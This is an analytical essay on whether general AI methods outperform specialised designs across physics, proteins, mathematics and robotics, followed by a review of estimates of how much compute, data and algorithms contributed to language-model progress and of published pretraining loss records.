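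A large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so it supplies much of the 20,000 orientations needed, but no dataset could supply all 30! orderings of the atoms. Bigi and colleagues therefore don't build rotational symmetry into their networks, but they keep the rule that the order of the atoms doesn't matter. On large datasets, these networks could be faster and more accurate than fully symmetric ones, though they often needed more passes through the data. Averaging the predictions over several rotations removes most of the remaining error in symmetry. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that enlarging such networks from 3 million to 65 million parameters reduced both the overall error and the error in symmetry on every dataset.

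The newest comparison reverses Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's ranking. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three existing networks on 10,000 to 1.16 million crystal and other material structures. The exponent for data was 0.21 for M3GNet, which uses only distances and angles, 0.43 for the equivariant MACE, and 0.64 for PET, the unconstrained design that Bigi and colleagues use.

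These exponents exaggerate PET's prospects, since they describe how fast each loss approaches its own floor, and PET's fitted floor is higher than MACE's. According to the fits, PET's loss was about a third lower than MACE's with 10,000 structures but only a fifth lower with the full set. Keane and colleagues tested just one configuration of each network, and the exponents changed by a factor of up to two when they picked the training structures differently.

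Built-in symmetry gives a head start in the best-matched experiment and a growing advantage in the largest set of experiments. Strong general networks have caught up in other experiments, so it is too early to call symmetry a permanent exception to Sutton's lesson.

### Proteins

Danilo Rezende had said that built-in knowledge was essential in protein folding, and his colleagues at DeepMind then solved much of the problem with AlphaFold 2, a highly specialised network. In 2020 it won the main contest in predicting protein structure with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly 3 for the next best entry.

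John Jumper and colleagues built three kinds of knowledge into it:

- *Evolution.* The network receives related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
- *Geometry.* The distances among three points constrain one another, so the network revises its estimate for each pair of amino acids by looking at every third one. These are called triangle updates.
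- *Rotation.* The final part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and reaches the same structure whichever way the protein is turned.

AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues published in 2024, dropped AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry of rotations and rigid amino acids, and greatly simplified its use of related protein sequences. It learned to handle rotation from randomly rotated examples. Its accuracy on single proteins rose slightly, from about 86 to 87 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it was much better at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets. It could also handle DNA and small molecules, which are not made of amino acids. In this case, removing built-in knowledge made the system more general without making it less accurate. But AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle updates, and it tended to invent structure in parts of a protein that have none. The team corrected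 this by training it on predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model, which in effect moved some of the old design's knowledge into the data.

Apple's SimpleFold (2025) removed the triangle updates as well, along with the related proteins. Yuyang Wang and colleagues built it from ordinary transformer layers at several sizes. On CAMEO22, a collection of fairly typical proteins, the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, scored about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.86. On the harder proteins of the 2020 contest, it scored about 0.72 and AlphaFold 2 about 0.85. The smallest version, with 100 million parameters, scored only about 0.61 on those, so the gap narrowed as the network grew, although the largest version also had more training data.

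SimpleFold still relied heavily on specialised systems. Most of its roughly nine million training structures were predictions by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2, and its description of each sequence came from a separate network trained on millions of proteins. Like the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations, it therefore doesn't show that a general network could have learned as much without a specialised system's outputs, in this case from the roughly 170,000 experimental structures available to AlphaFold 2.

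### Mathematics

In mathematics, the general systems overtook the specialised ones. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, combined a small language model with a hand-written engine that derived every consequence of a geometric diagram. When the engine could not find a proof, the language model added a point or line to the diagram. AlphaGeometry was trained on 100 million artificial examples and solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, nearly as many as an average gold medallist, but it could do only geometry.

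AlphaProof was broader. It learned from a proof checker for Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

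A year later, two general language models, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think, each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. In 2026, general language models solved famous open problems.

The models still have some specialised support. Google gave Deep Think a selection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Developers still train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and mathematicians use Lean to verify long proofs. But the model no longer needs a formal language to reason, and the same model can write software or answer questions about history.

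This is the best support for claim C outside ordinary language tasks, although it was not a controlled comparison. The general models had far more pretraining than AlphaProof's network and used newer reinforcement learning methods. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because people have written down a great deal of it and checking a proof takes little effort. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, put AlphaProof's training at about 80 million formal problems, with feedback on each in less than a second. Few other sciences could provide so many problems with such fast feedback.

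### Robotics

No comparable record exists of how people move their hands. A robot can learn by imitating demonstrations, but a person has to provide them, usually by steering the robot or wearing a device that records the movement.

Robots do improve predictably with more varied training data. In a study presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places with new objects followed a rough power law in the number of different places and objects in training. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people working for an afternoon could collect enough varied examples for about 90% success on each of two tasks. This is encouraging for any one simple task, but household work includes thousands of tasks.

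Other data can replace some of the demonstrations. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The training used only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. More than 97% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web.

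In November 2025 another company, Generalist, reported the largest published test of scale, using a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The error in predicting a robot's next movements fell along a power law as the data grew. Networks with a billion parameters stopped benefiting, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. This is good evidence for claim B in robotics. But a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish a job, and neither company compared its model with a specialised design at several sizes.

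Data are the tighter limit. The 270,000 hours equal 31 years of continuous work, only about three times as long as MuZero played each Atari game. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take almost five years. Faster chips process recordings sooner, but a person still needs an hour to record an hour of work. Simulators avoid the wait, but engineers have to build and correct them.

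### Slow feedback and changing conditions

Rozanov and colleagues turn this difficulty into a general argument. They call the time between an AI system's prediction and the result of checking it the feedback information loop, or FIL. Their hypothesis is that as this time grows, it sets a fundamental limit on methods that rely purely on data. They note that several famous successes needed millions of checks, and calculate how long the checking would take, one after another:

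| Time per check | A thousand checks | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 694 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |

A chemical synthesis takes between an hour and several weeks to check, and an experiment in training language models can take months.

The chance of finding a solution in a given time depends on the number of checks M and on the probability p that a single attempt works:

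P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

For example, a laboratory might have ten benches, one week and a probability p = 0.001 that any one test succeeds. If each test takes an hour, the laboratory can run 1,680 tests and has an 81% chance of at least one success. If each takes a day, it can run only 70, and the chance falls to 7%. Expert knowledge that raised p to 0.02 would raise that chance to 76%.

Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on writing fast programs for graphics chips, where each check takes between 2 and 30 minutes. They split the job into the stages a human programmer would follow: making the program run, then making it correct, then making it fast. Language models guided this way outperformed existing methods at several model sizes. Because the guidance was given to a general model, the experiment is not evidence for specialised architectures. The checks were also far shorter than the delays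 of weeks or months that the hypothesis is mainly about.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion about built-in knowledge doesn't quite follow. A laboratory can run tests in parallel, as the formula allows, and it can store past results. Finding a protein's structure by experiment may take months, but AlphaFold 2 could check each prediction in a moment against structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. Pretraining on scientific papers can also raise p without anybody writing rules for the task. Slow feedback makes prior knowledge valuable, and a general model may be a good way to supply it. The hypothesis is most convincing for new problems that have neither stored results nor written advice.

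Data can also go out of date. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple expert models are safer than large networks in medicine and finance, where the rules keep changing. One example uses 68,546 intensive care stays and scores each model by the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 in the period it was trained on to 0.760 later, while the score of a simple formula with expert-chosen features stayed between 0.716 and 0.739.

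Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because its performance changed less. But the network's worst later score was 0.740, slightly above the simple model's best. A hospital might still prefer the simple model for reliability rather than accuracy, because it can predict how the model will perform. Lukas's broader survey found the expected pattern in 13 of 15 fields, though he selected the fields himself and calls the result exploratory.

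### The missing experiment on language models

Language models are the most general systems available, and people now give them tables, molecules and networks of relationships written out as text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, August 2026), a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, finds no evidence that language models have generally replaced specialised designs. They do compete well in some cases, such as predicting from a table with very few examples.

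Elsewhere, apparent successes often have another explanation. When one team removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, the remaining parts did as well or better. In another experiment, changing how the same graph was described in words changed accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. The wording should make little difference to a system that has grasped the graph's structure. Some good results on tables may also be due to the model having seen the tests in training.

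Rezaee also finds that several fields started with text alone and later put specialised parts back. For instance, protein researchers added symbols for three-dimensional shape to models that had processed only sequences. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved rather than disappeared. Brooks made a similar point about vision in 2019.

The review's standard is stricter than claim C requires. If a language model writes a program to analyse a graph, Rezaee credits the program with the computation and doesn't count this as replacement. That is sensible for a study of what language models compute internally, but a general system has still done the job the user wanted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* raises a related objection, that a system that uses a fixed budget on one task should beat one that divides the same budget among many. That holds when the tasks have nothing in common, but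 general language models improved at mathematics partly because learning one kind of task helped with others.

Rezaee ends by specifying a controlled experiment that would measure the remaining gap directly. To settle claim C, such an experiment would have to give both kinds of system the same information and compute, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. Existing studies come closest in physics and chemistry, where researchers can generate the data and know the symmetries exactly:

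| Domain | Supply of data | Speed of feedback | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Billions of labelled images | Immediate | General and convolutional networks equal at similar compute |
| Moving solid objects | As much as a simulator can produce | Immediate | Built-in symmetry halves the loss at every budget tested |
| Molecular forces | Millions of expensive calculations | Immediate, once calculated | Disputed: the gap widens in one study, and general networks match or lead in others |
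| Protein structure | Under 200,000 experimental structures in 2020; millions of predicted ones since | Immediate for known structures, months for new ones | General design close on typical proteins, behind on hard ones |
| Mathematics | A large written literature and millions of formal problems | Under a second for a formal proof | General language models ahead since 2025 |
| Robotics | Hundreds of thousands of hours, recorded in real time | Seconds to minutes per attempt | Steady gains from data; no comparison across sizes |
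| Programs for graphics chips | Plenty of code, but slow tests | 2 to 30 minutes | General models do better with human guidance |
| Intensive care | Tens of thousands of stays, under changing rules | Days or longer | Network slightly more accurate, simple formula more stable |

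## Statistical estimates of what compute, data and algorithms contributed

The language models that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used far more compute than GPT-3, but their developers had also changed the architecture, the training text and the training method. To judge claim C, that general AI depends mainly on computing power, we need to know how much each change contributed. Researchers can't rerun the past decade changing only compute, so they estimate the contributions from the published results of hundreds of models.

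### Effective compute

Researchers usually estimate gains in training efficiency by measuring how much less compute a later model needs to do as well as an earlier one. Suppose developers needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss in 2020 but only 25 in 2022. Training has become four times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so 100 units used in 2022 are equivalent to 400 units used in 2020.

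If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Because the factors multiply, researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where they add up:

- compute: log 4 / log 12 = 56%
- efficiency: log 3 / log 12 = 44%

The shares stay the same over any number of years. After five years, compute has grown about 1,000-fold, efficiency 243-fold and effective compute 250,000-fold, and compute's share is still 56%.

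These rates are close to those in common use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at about fivefold for the compute used by the largest models and two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies similar rates to get tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which it presents as conservative.

Researchers can measure compute fairly easily, but they estimate efficiency as whatever improvement the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output left over after accounting for labour and capital. An estimate made this way also includes the effects of everything the researchers failed to measure.

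Early estimates covered simpler cases. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much to progress as better hardware in fields that included chess and Go.

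### Language models up to 2023

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231. Then they added time to Hoffmann's scaling law:

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. If b is 0.7, one token is as effective as two tokens were a year earlier, since e^0.7 is about 2. The two rates add up to the growth rate of efficiency, because training compute is proportional to N × D. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and mostly left out the floor, E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data.

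Researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that amounts to a gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it accounts for about 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. With a halving time of 22 months, the nine-year efficiency gain is only 30-fold and compute's share is 80%. With a halving time of two months, the efficiency gain is more than ten quadrillion-fold, but the researchers themselves doubt rates that fast.

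Ho and colleagues also divided the credit by comparing pairs of models. They introduced the changes in every possible order and averaged each one's effect, a method called Shapley values. Overall, 60–95% of the improvement came from more compute and 5–40% from algorithms. Efficiency mattered most in the early years:

| From | To | Larger network | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
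| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The last row fits the history of the GPT models, which OpenAI enlarged far more than it redesigned. The Transformer improved on earlier architectures by as much as a roughly 9.6-fold increase in compute would have (interval 4.3 to 34.5), which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

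These results cover only pretraining, and nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. They also warn that some inventions may help only large models, in which case those inventions could not reduce the compute needed to train a small model by nearly that much.

### Which inventions account for the gain?

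In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions. These components included the activation function, the way the network represents word order, the normalisation that keeps its numbers in range, and the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. The researchers then measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach the same loss.

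Most of these inventions gave less than a twofold gain each. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because some of their effects overlap. From other studies, the team added gains of about 2-fold for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. The total at small scale is 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 in the estimated gain unexplained.

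Experiments that compared designs at several sizes accounted for much of the gain from better algorithms. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. The loss curves of a modern Transformer and one without the later improvements were nearly parallel, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

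Extended to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the curves give:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and both help mainly at large scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from data, tokenisers or inventions the team didn't test.

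### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

The calculation of effective compute assumes that a new method multiplies efficiency by the same number at every scale. Suppose instead that its advantage over the old method is k × C^s, where C is compute. Effective compute, measured in units of the old method, is then k × C^(1+s), and its logarithm has three parts:

log k + log C + s·log C

The first part comes from the invention and the second from compute, but the third exists only when a developer has both. With s = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the same invention eight times more valuable. Because compute rises every year, a formula that treats efficiency as a function of time counts this eightfold gain as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) concludes that the well-known eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind.

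Crediting the whole gain to compute would be equally arbitrary, since the extra compute would have achieved much less in an LSTM. Even the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train ever larger versions of a Transformer that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary one. These models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

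The experiments give much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows than of its current size. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, and the final figures extrapolate their curves over roughly five orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and got a gain of more than 20,000-fold. LSTMs might also have done better at large scale with decades of tuning, but researchers stopped trying once they had Transformers.

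### How much came from better data

Neither study isolates the effect of better data. Ho and colleagues can't tell whether a network improved because it learns more from each page or because its developer found better pages, and Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience in the field that better data contributed far more than most changes to the algorithms. On this view, it is misleading to call the whole remainder "algorithmic progress".

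Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the idea a year later in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and web pages linked from Reddit. The newest was a 2025 recipe and pages that a classifier had picked out of a scrape of the whole web. They gave all the models the same tokeniser and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

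At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the new data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the new recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined gain was 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate gains overlapped, as they did in Gundlach's ablations.

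Other work confirms that choosing text well saves compute, though the amount varies. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing documents that resemble test questions cut compute 1.8- to 2.8-fold compared with using a strong existing collection. The savings held from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, but the best degree of selection changed with model size. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites 6- to 9-fold gains from selecting, cleaning and generating text.

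Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Much of that work made it possible to use more compute, by keeping huge training runs stable and fitting them into memory, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit. Careful selection of training text may also help large models less, because they have the capacity to absorb mediocre text and need so much text that a strict filter would leave too little. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, so the gains from better selection must eventually run out.

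Some improvements in data come from compute used earlier to train another model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers leave out the compute used to train the large model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the decline that cheaper hardware does not.

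Better data has made training more efficient partly by putting more human knowledge into it. This fits poorly with claim A, that people can take hand-built knowledge out of a system without loss. A filter for educational pages contains a judgement about what is worth learning, and companies now also pay experts to write examples and build practice tasks. Millidge takes the need for so much of this work as a sign that current systems lack some core ability to learn.

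### Newer estimates

Later studies use benchmark scores instead of loss, which lets them include some effects of post-training. One of the largest, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer, and treated the remaining differences in scores as specific to each model.

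From the first part of this period to the last, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small, lesser-known ones. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as compute-efficient as models near the bottom. Mertens and colleagues nevertheless attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, because the compute used for the top model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold.

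That share is probably too high. The top early model in their data was Meta's Llama 2, but OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, so the comparison starts below the true frontier. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 14-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. With a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency, compute's share would then be about 57%.

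Efficiency clearly mattered more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Matching an existing result is easier than achieving it first, partly because of distillation, so estimates based on catching up are high. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, suggests 60-fold a year in its title, but Epoch AI lists Scher's median estimate as 16-fold and overall guess as 20-fold.

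Most tests are useful for only a short time, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 of them into a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model scores well on an old test and poorly on a new one, its results show how much harder the new test is, so later models that take the new test can be placed on the same scale. The paper's main estimate was sixfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 50-fold for different families of models.

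The last column below shows what each estimate would imply if compute grew fivefold a year:

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.6-fold | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and training, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining up to 2023 | About 3-fold | 59% |
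| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2- to 50-fold) | 41% |

The studies measure different things, so averaging their estimates would not help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which reviews the estimates for an economic model of AI research, also finds that they disagree by an order of magnitude. "About half" is a fair summary of compute's share, but a quarter or three quarters would be hard to rule out.

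### Weaknesses of the data

Leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of text they use. Researchers must leave these models out or guess their compute, and a few guesses can determine the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison to a full year gives an efficiency gain of a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Companies publish even less about the compute they use for post-training, which has produced many recent improvements.

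Benchmarks also add noise to these estimates. Developers can train specifically for well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is for ordinary users. Tests can also understate progress by missing a new ability altogether.

Compute, data and algorithms also improved together, so a statistical fit can easily confuse their effects. The formula used by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumes that every laboratory is equally efficient on a given date. But Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. If they use less because they can get good results with less, the fit overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

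The second error seems more likely, because the exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but only about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so their rate could be nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a threefold gain per year to a factor of 3^(1/9), a gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents may differ for other reasons, including the much wider range of models in the published data. Ho has accepted that the objection may be devastating.

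Even a perfect fit would leave out the compute that developers use to find better algorithms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests every change to its pretraining recipe. The team trains models at a range of sizes, with and without the change, and calculates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. It adopts the change only if the saving is reliable across sizes and nothing else gets worse. These experiments use compute to produce gains that later count as algorithmic in the statistics. An invention that helps only large models takes especially large amounts of compute to discover, because small experiments may show no benefit.

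### Scaled up or redesigned?

Together, the estimates suggest that progress came from repeatedly redesigning networks as well as scaling them up, although the gains from redesign were uneven. By Gundlach's extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match a good Transformer of 2023, equivalent to about five more years of fivefold annual growth in compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers supplied most of that saving, while the many smaller changes to the Transformer supplied little. Developers seem to have improved their data more steadily.

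Redesign without scale would have achieved even less. At the size of Gundlach's experiments, all the known improvements together are equivalent to less than a 100-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold in nine years. The Transformer replaced the LSTM because it used extra compute more effectively to lower the loss, and Sutton recommends this kind of method in his essay. Developers still had to find it, and if compute stopped growing, part of the algorithmic progress measured in these studies would stop too.

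## What laboratory records show about progress from 2023 to 2026

In the autumn of 2026, some numbers that outside researchers had been guessing became public. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded with its own figures. An independent group also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring how fast its models were improving. We can use these records to examine more directly whether larger pretraining runs explain recent progress.

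### The stall of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI used to scale up each GPT model about a hundredfold over the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. By the end of 2024 this seemed to have stopped. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, describes a year in which companies kept releasing better small and mid-sized models but no new large ones. Google had not replaced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic had quietly dropped its promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year. Bloomberg and The Information reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

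OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-5 followed that summer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the series.

A scaling law predicts loss, so a disappointing product doesn't show that the law has failed. On the measure OpenAI later published, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. That is 3% lower, about the drop that GPT-3's scaling law predicts from doubling compute. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 used several times as much compute as GPT-4o, so it probably did fall short of the old trend, although nobody has published the trend for this measure.

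The companies also had practical reasons to hold back. Continuing the series would have meant pretraining GPT-5 with about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimates that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments. Large models also cost more to use. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the newer, smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat it on several tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that it performed as well as expected, and that Anthropic used it to write training data and judge answers for Sonnet. If so, the large run contributed to progress, but only through a smaller model.

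Meanwhile, progress on benchmarks sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Larger pretraining runs can't explain the acceleration, because pretraining runs weren't growing at the time.

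### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports the loss of the company's base models, the networks as they come out of pretraining. OpenAI measures them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models' average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, respectively. The losses are much lower than GPT-3's 1.73 on web text because code is repetitive.

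Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's abilities come from one simple process, learning to predict, even though the field looks like a collection of separate techniques. In his account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a network to predict a huge body of text, and then draws out what the network has learned through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He associates fluent conversation with a prediction loss near 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics with anything below 0.8. OpenAI's staff had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the important results began only when they switched to a model with a loss of 0.76.

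Pachocki's view is close to Gwern Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis, except that Pachocki writes about loss and Branwen mostly about size. The difference matters for claim B, because developers can also lower the loss with better data or a better algorithm. Pachocki's view could therefore be right even if networks had stopped growing.

The story about mathematics is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the timing can't show that lower loss was the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that it happened but points out that everything about the models was improving over the same months. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have said in advance which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. In 2020, Branwen also expected new abilities without knowing which ones.

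Pachocki acknowledges other limits to using loss as a measure of progress. Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare. Predicting code well is not itself a task anyone needs done. Reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. He expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears that minimum, while each small improvement brings a larger increase in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because a flattening loss curve would not be evidence for or against it.

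As thezvi notes, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

### The sudden fall in 2026

After GPT-5.2, pretraining loss fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The multiple depends on the fit, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. It adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index did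 not speed up to the same degree.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but grants that OpenAI has little held-out code to measure on. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which complicates the comparison. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token. Left uncorrected, this would hide some progress in 2024 and make the stall look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce a fall two years later. A shift in training data is a more plausible explanation. If OpenAI trained its newer models on much more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose.

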